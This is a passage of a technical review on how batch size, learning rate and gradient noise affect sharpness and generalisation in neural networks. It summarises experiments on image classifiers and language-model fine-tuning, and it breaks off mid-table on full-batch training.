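Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts performance on new data. They first measured it for 56 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different settings. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but their correlation with sharpness was close to zero or, for some versions of the measure, negative, meaning that flatter networks made more errors. They also measured sharpness for 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned (trained further) on the same sentence-comparison task with a different random seed. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

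Many of these models had not fitted their training data perfectly, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to that of Keskar and colleagues. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks tended to have lower test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. For the vision transformers, it was −0.68 for one version.

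They did find that sharpness was consistently lower at higher learning rates, whether or not those rates helped. They point out that the learning rate, batch size and momentum all affect the amount of noise in SGD, and that earlier studies of sharpness often varied these settings. In such studies, noise could have changed both sharpness and test accuracy without one causing the other. This explanation fits the table above as well as the flat-minimum explanation, because Keskar and colleagues changed only the batch size.

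The right measure of sharpness may also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Average sharpness identifies the solutions that generalise well if only a few inputs matter, but worst-case sharpness is more suitable if most of them do. In that second case, the two measures can rank the same solutions in opposite orders.

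Later papers have not settled the question. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces another measure that rescaling leaves unchanged and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, but notes that other measures with this property can differ in how well they predict generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that raising the batch size from 32 to 512 on MNIST made networks about 185 times sharper and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. The paper's theory, in which sharpness is proportional to batch size, predicts only a 16-fold increase. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less clear, partly because the networks trained with a batch size of 32 had not converged after 30 epochs. There is fairly good evidence that larger batches lead to sharper solutions on small image tasks, but much weaker evidence that this sharpness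 is what lowers test accuracy.

### Flatness and fine-tuning in language models

Flatness could matter for language models in a different way. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on narrower data, for example to make it follow instructions. They may also quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. Both change the weights, and Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for the damage this does to what the model has already learned:

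increase in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of movement)

If two models have the same pre-training loss, the flatter one should therefore lose less during fine-tuning. This argument doesn't need a train–test gap, and it is less vulnerable to the rescaling objection because fine-tuning moves the weights. The two versions of the ReLU network above are equally good before fine-tuning, but if fine-tuning raised b by 0.1, the second would get much worse than the first.

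In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for language models that had equal pre-training loss but performed differently on later tasks. They generated artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until their loss was close to that minimum. They trained one model of 235 million parameters normally and another with an added objective designed to make it worse at later tasks. Both reached a loss of 3.20, but on one later task the normal model scored 55.7% and the other 50.2%. The curvature of the loss, summed over all the weights, was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the other. When they continued training ordinary models after the loss had levelled off, curvature kept falling and accuracy on later tasks kept rising.

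They also prove that, under certain conditions, SGD drifts towards flatter solutions even if every example is new. Gradient noise disappears when an image classifier fits every training example perfectly. But it persists in a language model because more than one word could often fill a gap, so even the best possible model has some loss. Among solutions with the lowest possible loss, this noise slowly moves the weights towards those with less total curvature. The drift per update is proportional to η²/(4B).

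This version of the flat-minimum argument doesn't assume a fixed training set, but it still requires many equally good solutions and a model that has already reached one of them. Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally difficult with real text. The formula predicts slower drift with larger batches at a given learning rate, but they used 4,096 sequences per batch throughout, so they didn't test that prediction. Under the linear scaling rule, the formula gives the same amount of drift per example whatever the batch size.

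In more realistic training, the model with the lower loss can also be more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after the same kind of instruction tuning it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and worse on several reasoning and knowledge tests. They did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

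To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions worsened, so longer training had made it sharper. The result does not concern batch size, since they varied the number of tokens.

Watts and colleagues have stronger evidence that flatness itself matters, because they changed it deliberately. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training away from steep regions by taking each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They pre-trained models of 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens with either SAM or standard Adam, then fine-tuned them on computer code. At equal performance on code, the loss on text like the pre-training data had risen by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for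 the Adam model. SAM models also forgot less when the two had equal pre-training loss, so having learned less during pre-training does not fully explain their advantage.

A larger test gave similar results. Watts and colleagues trained an existing billion-parameter model on a further 50 billion tokens, with and without SAM. The SAM version initially scored slightly worse on benchmarks, averaging 42.9 against 43.2, but it lost 31% less performance when they fine-tuned it on mathematics and 40% less when they stored its weights in 4 bits. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a music dataset, so the benefit seems to depend on the new data.

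Watts and colleagues found that higher learning rates during pre-training also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pre-training loss worse. They explain this by the limit on stable step lengths. With a learning rate of η, gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds about 2/η, so a higher learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions even without gradient noise. The result therefore may not extend to smaller batches, although they too increase the effect of gradient noise. Watts and colleagues did not compare batch sizes.

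Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models of 170 million parameters with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. They then plotted how the loss changed as they moved the final weights in a random direction. Smaller batches led to wider valleys, and larger batches led to deeper ones, with a lower final loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noise. In their theory, training favours wide valleys over deep ones more strongly as the learning rate rises or the batch size falls.

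However, every run lasted 20,480 updates, so the model with the largest batch was trained on about 160 billion tokens and the model with the smallest on about 10 billion. Springer and colleagues had found that training on more tokens makes a model sharper, which could explain some or all of the difference in width. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so it is also unknown whether the wider valleys would have been useful.

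In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) trained models of 280 million parameters at one small and one large batch size, using the same number of tokens for both (about 25 billion) and repeating no data. They also varied the setting that controls how far back Adam's average of squared gradients reaches. A longer average led to flatter solutions with the small batch and sharper ones with the large batch. The effect of batch size on sharpness therefore depends on this setting, and comparing batch sizes at only one value of it could be misleading. They mention fine-tuning and quantisation as reasons to care about sharpness, but did not test either.

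Two other papers compare batch sizes and measure performance on downstream tasks, though without fine-tuning. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, one model trained with a small batch throughout, while another started with a small batch and moved to larger ones. The second model needed 43% fewer updates, finished with a loss within 0.006 of the first and did about as well on downstream tasks. The result gives no sign of a hidden benefit from keeping batches small, but the early small-batch phase resembles the warm starts that worked for Keskar and colleagues. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports that, for models trained repeatedly on the same text, the batch size with the lowest validation loss was also about the best for downstream tasks. None of these papers fine-tunes small-batch and large-batch models with equal pre-training loss, so they don't test how batch size affects forgetting.

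## Learning rate, batch size and the strength of noise: Smith and Le

Keskar and colleagues varied only the batch size, but the learning rate also determines how far gradient noise moves the weights. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, combined batch size, learning rate and training set size into a single measure of noise. They argued that a network does best on new data at an intermediate value of this measure. Under their theory, large batches therefore work better when the learning rate or training set is large enough, and small batches are not inherently better.

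### The noise scale

Smith and Le treat SGD as an approximation to a continuous process in which the weights slide downhill while random forces push them about. The equation for such a process is a stochastic differential equation. For a single weight θ it is

dθ/dt = −N × G(θ) + noise

where N is the number of training examples and G is their average gradient, so N × G is the gradient of the loss summed over the training set. Over a short time t, the noise moves the weight by a random amount with mean zero and variance g × σ² × t. Here σ² is the variance of single-example gradients, and g is the noise scale, the quantity they want to find.

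One SGD update moves the weight by −ηG on average, which takes the continuous process a time of η/N. If the batch is drawn without replacement, its gradient noise has variance σ² × (1/B − 1/N), and multiplying the gradient by η multiplies this variance by η². The continuous process therefore matches SGD if

g × σ² × η/N = η² × σ² × (1/B − 1/N)

which gives

g = η × (N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B

Doubling the learning rate (ε in Smith and Le) doubles the noise scale, and doubling the batch size roughly halves it. Momentum multiplies the noise scale by 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum coefficient, so the common setting of m = 0.9 makes it ten times as large.

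The derivation assumes that the learning rate is small enough for the gradient to change little during one update. It also assumes that the gradients of different examples are independent, which is not true with batch normalisation, and that the noise follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies the bell curve for large batches if the noise does not have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large gradients are very rare. The simpler form ηN/B also holds only when N is much larger than B. Smith and Le checked the bell curve for one weight of one network at the start of training. The distribution of gradients from single images had two separate peaks, but the distribution of averages over 30 images had one peak and a slight skew.

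Later papers often leave out N and use the temperature, T = η/B. Both g and T describe the same random movement, but writing the equation with the average loss instead of the summed loss changes the unit of time and removes the factor of N, so g is about N × T. For a fixed training set, the choice between them makes no difference. If the training set grows, T must fall to keep g constant, and Smith and Le's reason for keeping g constant comes from Bayesian statistics.

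### Depth and breadth

The Bayesian evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all the weights that seemed plausible before training. Near a minimum θ₀ of a model with one weight, it is approximately

evidence ≈ exp(−[C(θ₀) + ½ ln(C″(θ₀)/λ)])

where C is the summed loss plus an L2 penalty (an extra cost for large weights), C″ is its curvature and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term in the square brackets is smaller for deeper minima and the second is smaller for broader ones. A model with many weights has one logarithm for each direction of curvature.

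Suppose a sharp minimum has C = 1 and C″/λ = 10,000, while a flat one has C = 3 and C″/λ = 10. The terms in brackets add up to 5.6 for the sharp minimum and 4.2 for the flat one. The evidence for the flat minimum is about four times as high, even though it fits the training data worse.

Measuring the weight in units a tenth as large makes its value ten times as large and divides both C″ and λ by 100. Their ratio, and therefore the score, stays the same. Smith and Le use this to answer the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues, but their answer depends on rescaling λ along with the weights. If λ stays fixed, the two equivalent ReLU networks described earlier have different L2 penalties and can have different scores. Smith and Le also note that some changes of units alter the approximate formula but not the evidence itself.

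To connect evidence with noise, Smith and Le consider an idealised process whose noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points. If it runs for long enough at the right temperature, the probability of ending in a given valley is proportional to the evidence for that valley. They propose that gradient noise has a similar effect. Training gives too much weight to a valley's depth when there is too little noise, and to its breadth when there is too much. Because the evidence uses the loss summed over all examples, a better fit counts for more as the training set grows, so the ideal temperature falls. Keeping g constant lowers the temperature accordingly.

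Real gradient noise is not uniform, as Smith and Le acknowledge. Wang and Wu (2023) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the noise shrinks as the loss falls in linear models and two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss. For linear models, they also prove that the noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. The link between batch size and evidence is therefore an analogy that needs experimental support.

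Smith and Le tested the evidence directly on a linear classifier trained on 800 handwritten zeros and ones. As they varied the regularisation strength λ, the evidence was highest at the same value that gave the lowest test loss. However, they saw no large-batch gap in linear models, which have no sharp minima to avoid. They did see a gap in a neural network, but they trained it without regularisation, and the formula for the evidence gives no finite value when λ is zero.

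### An intermediate best batch size

That network had one layer of 800 hidden units. Smith and Le trained it on only 1,000 MNIST images so that they could compare small batches with the full training set. They used a learning rate of 1.0 and momentum of 0.9. Training with a batch size of 30 converged more slowly than full-batch training, but after about a thousand updates it gave clearly higher test accuracy.

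Smith and Le then trained networks with batch sizes from 1 to 1,000, for 10,000 updates each. Networks with batches of about 10 or fewer failed to train, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate size. The full-batch network went through the data 10,000 times, compared with 300 times for a batch size of 30, so too little training is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

However, the learning rate was the same for every batch size, so changing the batch size also changed the temperature. When Smith and Le varied the learning rate, the best batch size rose in proportion to it over a hundredfold range. The highest accuracy began to fall only when the learning rate reached about 3. Within that range, a larger batch with a higher learning rate did as well as a smaller batch with a lower one.

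The network was also overfitting. By the end of training, test cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was rising for both batch sizes, although it was lower for the small batch. When Smith and Le added an L2 penalty, the accuracy gap between the batch sizes shrank considerably and cross-entropy stopped getting worse. The full-batch network with the penalty had slightly lower accuracy than the small-batch network without it, but better cross-entropy. In this experiment, an explicit penalty could provide much of the benefit of gradient noise.

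Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, found a similar overlap in one of their two image tasks. When they trained a convolutional network to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10, stopping each run when test error was lowest removed most of the effect of learning rate and batch size. Early stopping made little difference to that effect for a fully connected network that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even. Noise can therefore help by limiting overfitting, but this doesn't explain every case.

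### Larger datasets and a single pass

At a fixed learning rate, the batch size must grow with the training set to keep g the same. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50,000 training images and a batch size of 128, and ignoring momentum, g is 0.1 × (50,000/128 − 1), or about 39. With 5 million images and the same learning rate, a batch size of 12,800 gives the same g.

Smith and Le tested this by varying the number of MNIST images. The best batch size increased with the training set, roughly in proportion once there were about 20,000 images, and the large-batch gap narrowed. They suggested that companies could enlarge their batches as they collected more data, and expected large-batch training to become more common. But they kept the number of updates at 10,000, so the number of epochs stays the same if the batch grows in proportion to the dataset. The experiment therefore does not show what happens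 when the number of epochs falls to one.

In a single pass, the number of updates is N/B, so g is approximately the learning rate times the number of updates. To keep both g and the learning rate constant, a developer would have to keep the number of updates fixed and use any extra data to enlarge the batches. With the 391 updates of the example above, a run on 6.3 trillion tokens, like those of Liu and colleagues, would need batches of 16 billion tokens, more than 7,000 times the size they used in the first phase for their smaller model. This is only an illustration, because learning rates for Adam and SGD are not comparable, but a language model could hardly learn much in 391 updates.

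Using temperature leads to a different prediction. Smith and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on gradient noise, define temperature without N and conjecture that the best temperature does not depend on the number of epochs. If the best temperature also did not depend on the length of a single pass, the best batch size at a given learning rate would not grow with the data. But the conjecture is about training on repeated data, where a longer run adds no new examples, so it doesn't show which of the two predictions is right.

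The Bayesian reason for keeping g constant is also weaker in single-pass training. It depends on training lasting long enough for the weights to reach a steady state, in which the probability of finding them in any given valley no longer changes. Sclocchi and Wyart point out that SGD training generally stops before that, even with repeated data. Language-model developers stop training while the loss is still falling.

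Sclocchi and Wyart explain the effect of dataset size differently. They analysed a perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on data where only one input determines the correct label. Gradient noise increases the weights on the irrelevant inputs to a size set by η/B. To classify every training example correctly despite these weights, the perceptron needs a larger weight on the useful input. A larger training set contains more borderline examples, which require a still larger weight. On this account, dataset size matters because training continues until the model fits every example, which does not happen in single-pass language-model training.

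They also found that temperature stops describing training above a certain batch size. In their MNIST experiments, this limit grew in proportion to the number of training examples raised to the power of 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the set-up, so a hundredfold increase in data would raise it by a factor of only 2.5 or 6.3. A batch size that grew in proportion to the dataset would eventually exceed this limit, though the limit is not itself the best batch size.

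Evidence from language models supports only part of Smith and Le's prediction. In both the diffusion-model experiments and the analysis by Shulgin and colleagues, both described earlier, the best batch size grows with the number of tokens, but at different rates. Neither result depends on noise improving generalisation. When Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps in single-pass training, larger batches consistently reached a lower loss, whereas accuracy in Smith and Le's experiment peaked at an intermediate size. Longer runs may well need larger batches, but Smith and Le's theory does not reliably predict how much larger.

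### Raising the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate

Training programs usually lower the learning rate during a run, which also reduces the noise. In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) proposed raising the batch size instead. They compared the process to annealing, in which a metal cools gradually. Strong noise early lets the network explore, and weaker noise later lets it settle.

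They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a standard schedule that divided the learning rate by five at three points. They then tried multiplying the batch size by five at those points instead, up to 5,120, and lowered the learning rate only after reaching that limit. All the schedules in the table used the same number of epochs. Each accuracy is the median of five runs.

| Schedule | Starting learning rate | Starting batch size | Updates | Test accuracy |
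|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling learning rate | 0.1 | 128 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Rising batch size | 0.1 | 128 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
| Rising batch size | 0.5 | 640 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Rising batch size, momentum 0.98 instead of 0.9 | 0.5 | 3,200 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

Training loss followed almost the same curve whether the learning rate was lowered or the batch size was raised. On ImageNet, a different network reached 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy in two runs with a falling learning rate, and 78.1% and 76.8% in two runs that raised the batch size from 8,192 to 81,920 after 30 epochs. Raising the batch size reduced the number of updates from about 14,000 to fewer than 6,000.

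These results show that a network does not need small batches throughout training to generalise well. They are weaker evidence that gradient noise leads to better minima. Dividing the learning rate by five or multiplying the batch size by five reduces each example's influence, η/B, by a factor of five. The stale-gradient argument of Masters and Luschi, which does not depend on gradient noise, therefore also predicts similar results, as long as the weights move little between updates.

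Keeping η/B constant does not always preserve accuracy. Smith and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet by starting with batches of 8,192 and switching to 16,384 after 30 epochs. When they used 16,384 from the start and doubled the initial learning rate, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

Zhou and colleagues likewise predict that raising the batch size and lowering the learning rate should have similar effects in language models. The exchange may be different with Adam. For that optimiser, *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) doubles the batch size and divides the learning rate by √2 each time a schedule would otherwise halve it.

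### A bias towards agreement between batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) later gave an explanation that does not rely on random fluctuations, in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They start from the usual practice of shuffling the data and using each example once per epoch. If the learning rate is very small, the weights barely move during an epoch, and their total movement is roughly proportional to the sum of all the batch gradients at the starting point. That sum is the same in any order, so the gradient noise cancels by the end of the epoch. The stochastic differential equation leaves out this cancellation because it models every batch as a fresh random draw from the whole training set.

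At a somewhat higher learning rate, the gradients change during the epoch, as in Masters and Luschi's equations, which adds a correction that depends on the order of the batches. Smith and colleagues averaged the correction over every possible order and found that SGD behaves, on average, as if it were minimising a modified loss:

L_modified = L + (η/4) × average of |∇L_k|²

where L is the ordinary training loss and ∇L_k is the gradient on batch k. The average has two parts, the squared length of the full gradient and the spread of the batch gradients around it. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −1 for a single weight, the full gradient is 1 and the average square is 5, of which 4 comes from the spread. If both gradients are 1, the average square is only 1. SGD therefore has a bias towards places where the batches agree.

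For small batches drawn from a large training set, the spread part of the penalty is proportional to η/B. This is the same ratio as in the temperature, but here it describes a bias in the average path of training.

To test the theory, Smith and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs. At a low learning rate of 1/512, explicitly adding the penalty to the loss raised test accuracy. The best penalty strength was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. The results support the idea that a high learning rate helps partly because it introduces this penalty.

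They also tested temperature directly by making several smaller updates on each batch before moving to the next. The stochastic differential equation predicts that this should make little difference if the total step for each batch stays the same, whereas the modified loss predicts a weaker penalty. In a larger ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one update per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, even though the network trained with sixteen made sixteen times as many updates over the same 400 epochs. For this network, temperature alone could not explain the benefit of SGD.

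The derivation requires ηN/B, the learning rate times the number of updates per epoch, to be small. This quantity is nearly equal to g. It was 39 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example and about 24 even at the best learning rate in the 6,400-epoch experiment. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme and warn that the omitted terms may matter more for larger datasets.

The calculation covers only one epoch, but it does not transfer easily to single-pass training. In a single pass, ηN/B covers the entire run, so making it small would leave the model little time to learn. One could instead apply the calculation to a short stretch of training, but the examples in that stretch would be only a random sample from the source. Their gradients would differ by chance from the gradient of the expected loss, so the noise that cancels over a complete epoch of repeated data would remain.

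## Whether the large-batch gap survives equal training and tuning

Models trained with large batches may do worse only because they get too few updates or a badly chosen learning rate. Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, as Shallue and colleagues point out, and presumably computed batch normalisation over the whole batch, which can lower accuracy by itself. If choices like these caused the large-batch gap, it should disappear when they are corrected.

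### Longer training and higher learning rates

Hoffer and colleagues trained six image classifiers, three of which used designs from Keskar and colleagues, with either a small batch of 128 images (256 for one network) or a large batch of 4,096. They then added three changes to the large-batch training, one at a time. First, they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the batch sizes, usually √32 or about 5.7, which keeps the variance of the noise in each update constant. Next, they computed batch normalisation over groups of 128 images, which they call ghost batch normalisation. Finally, they lengthened the large-batch run until it made as many updates as the small-batch one. The table shows validation accuracy as the changes accumulate.

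| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
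| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

For the ResNet, changes to the learning rate and normalisation together closed about two-thirds of the gap, and longer training closed the rest. When trained for the same number of updates, five of the six large-batch networks did better than their small-batch versions.

More training helped even though Keskar and colleagues had already trained until the loss stopped falling. Hoffer and colleagues found that a network can keep improving without any visible sign of it. When they kept the learning rate high after validation error had levelled off, the network was more accurate once they lowered the rate. Meanwhile, the weights kept moving away from their starting point, by a distance that grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going twice as far as 1,000 updates takes them would require about a million. Hoffer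 and colleagues still assumed that flat minima generalise better, but they thought large-batch runs missed them because they made too few updates.

Matching the small-batch result this way takes much more compute, since a run with batches 32 times larger has to process 32 times as many images. Goyal and colleagues matched it on ImageNet without extra epochs. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs at every batch size, which is about 450,000 updates with 256 images per batch but 14,000 with 8,192. They always computed batch normalisation over 32 images. Each error rate below is an average over five runs.

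| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root scaling) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 0.1 for five epochs, then a jump | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | gradual rise over five epochs | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | gradual | 24.79% |

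The large-batch gap was 18 percentage points when the learning rate was left at 0.1, but 0.14 points with linear scaling and a gradual warm-up, which is close to the random variation between runs.

Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches mainly cause optimisation problems. Without warm-up, the large-batch network's training error was about 2.1 points higher than the small-batch network's, which is more than enough to explain its extra 1.2 points of validation error. The network trained with a batch size of 16,384 also did worse on its training data. Networks trained with batches of up to 8,192 were equally useful as starting points for object detection, a different task. Adding four times as many new images to the training set barely changed the batch size at which accuracy began to suffer.

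That limit depends partly on the training method. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, used a different optimiser during warm-up, a slower start and modified batch normalisation. They reached 74.9% accuracy in 90 epochs with a batch of about 32,000. They describe this as comparable to earlier results, although Goyal and colleagues' network had reached about 76.3% with a batch of 8,192.

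### Tuning each batch size separately

Hoffer and colleagues found that linear scaling worked less well than square-root scaling on CIFAR-10, the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues found on ImageNet. Shallue and colleagues tuned hyperparameters separately for each batch size instead of using a scaling rule. They did this for 35 workloads, each a combination of a dataset, a network and an optimiser. For each batch size they usually tried 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum and learning-rate schedule, if any, and they trained 168,160 models in total.

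"Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training" reports how many updates each batch size needed to reach a target error on held-out data. In every workload, doubling the batch at first halved the number of updates. Further doublings reduced it by less, and eventually not at all. Depending on the workload, the reduction began to shrink at a batch size between 16 and 8,192. A larger batch never needed more updates than a smaller one. The best learning rate usually rose with the batch size, but it did not reliably follow either the linear or the square-root scaling rule, and in some cases it fell.

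Shallue and colleagues also compared the lowest error each batch size achieved, because a target that every batch size can reach gives little evidence of which would eventually do best. They used two sets of small images and a collection of news text. Larger batches did better when every batch size was given the same number of updates, but smaller ones did better when each was given the same number of epochs. On the image sets they could train until performance had nearly levelled off, and by then the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. They reported no evidence that larger batches necessarily make a model worse.

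One result from Shallue and colleagues complicates this. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches above 16,384, they could not reach their target of 25% error within the training budget until they added label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. Label smoothing lowered error by up to a percentage point with large batches but had no visible effect with small ones, and it reduced overfitting in the large-batch runs. They acknowledge that this fits the idea that small-batch noise acts as a regulariser, but argue that another regulariser can take its place, though a stronger L2 penalty and added random noise had both failed.

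### When noise or curvature limits the learning rate

In their 2020 paper on gradient noise, Smith and colleagues replied that many earlier comparisons could not have detected a benefit from noise. Their argument starts from the highest learning rate at which training is stable. For a single weight with loss λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, an update without noise gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ) × θ

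The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate η must be below 2/λ, where λ is the curvature. With λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the weight at each update, but a rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5 and training diverges. A network has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest one, λmax, limits the learning rate to below 2/λmax.

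When the batch is small, the best learning rate is well below the limit of 2/λmax, because a higher one would make the updates too noisy. Smith and colleagues call this the noise-dominated regime. In this regime, the linear scaling rule keeps the temperature, η/B, constant, so large and small batches should perform about equally well over the same number of epochs. As the batch grows, the learning rate eventually nears 2/λmax and can rise no further. In this curvature-dominated regime, a still larger batch lowers the temperature and reduces the number of updates.

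Smith and colleagues saw this change when they trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. With plain SGD, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size up to about 512, then levelled off. Test accuracy was steady up to the same point and fell beyond it. Momentum made no difference to accuracy with small batches but improved it with larger ones, because it partly cancels back-and-forth movement in steep directions. On ImageNet, raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 76.1% with plain SGD but only to 76.8% with momentum.

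Goyal and colleagues' success with batches of up to 8,192 is therefore not evidence against a benefit from noise. If linear scaling still worked at those sizes, the large-batch networks were probably trained at the same temperature as the small-batch ones and benefited equally from noise. A proper test needs batches so large that the learning rate can no longer be raised in proportion. It also needs the same number of updates for both batch sizes, because with the same number of epochs, networks trained with such large batches do worse even on their training data.

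### A gap with equal updates

Smith and colleagues ran this test on the same Wide-ResNet, giving every batch size 9,765 updates (the paper's introduction has 9,725). At every batch size, they used momentum, computed batch normalisation over 64 images and searched for the best learning rate. They trained 15 networks at each learning rate and averaged the results of the best 12. Because the number of updates is fixed, the batch size determines the number of epochs in the table.

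| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Larger batches do better up to a batch size of 2,048, as Shallue and colleagues found. Between 2,048 and 16,384, accuracy falls by 2.4 points even though the training loss falls to a third of its value at 2,048. Neither too few updates nor a failure to fit the training data can explain this drop, and Smith and colleagues had tuned the learning rate.

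The runs with larger batches also went over the same images many more times, which alone might have caused overfitting. Smith and colleagues checked that shorter runs with a batch size of 16,384 did no better. In a separate experiment with a batch size of 64, the same network's accuracy levelled off after about 800 epochs and did not get worse, even at 6,400. Repetition is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy with larger batches.

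Training for too many epochs is harder to rule out as the cause in some of their other experiments. Without batch normalisation, the Wide-ResNet was most accurate at a batch size of 128, with 94.6%, and fell to 93.8% at 1,024. But the run at 128 lasted 400 epochs, and at a fixed batch size of 64 this network started to get worse when trained for longer than that. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, has the same problem. Raising its batch size from 64 to 256 worsened its test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 81.7 to 92.2, while its perplexity on the training text improved from 23.3 to 15.7. The run at 256 lasted 160 epochs, and at a batch size of 64, test perplexity had begun to rise after 56.

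The size of the effect also varied. A larger Wide-ResNet with batch normalisation scored 2.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 8,192 than with 2,048, again despite a lower training loss. For an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, test error rose only from 2.91 to 2.98 when the batch size increased from 64 to 4,096.

Smith and colleagues also looked for the benefit of noise by keeping the batch size at 64 and varying the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. Over this 128-fold range, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, as one would expect if noise only hinders training and a longer run can use smaller steps. The learning rate that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of two, and without batch normalisation it didn't fall at all. When they tuned the starting and final learning rates separately,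 the best starting rate for test accuracy stopped changing beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. They concluded that noise helps mainly early in training.

This second result is weaker evidence for noise than the equal-update test. A high learning rate also keeps the weights out of steep regions, even without noise, and an experiment with a single batch size cannot separate the two effects. The autoencoder was again an exception. The learning rate that gave it the lowest test error fell as training got longer, apparently because higher rates made it overfit sooner. Smith and colleagues limit their conclusions to the networks and the type of learning-rate schedule they used.

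### Replacing the noise

Even if gradient noise helps, something else might have the same effect. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD's performance with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images in every update.

| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
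| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentle warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
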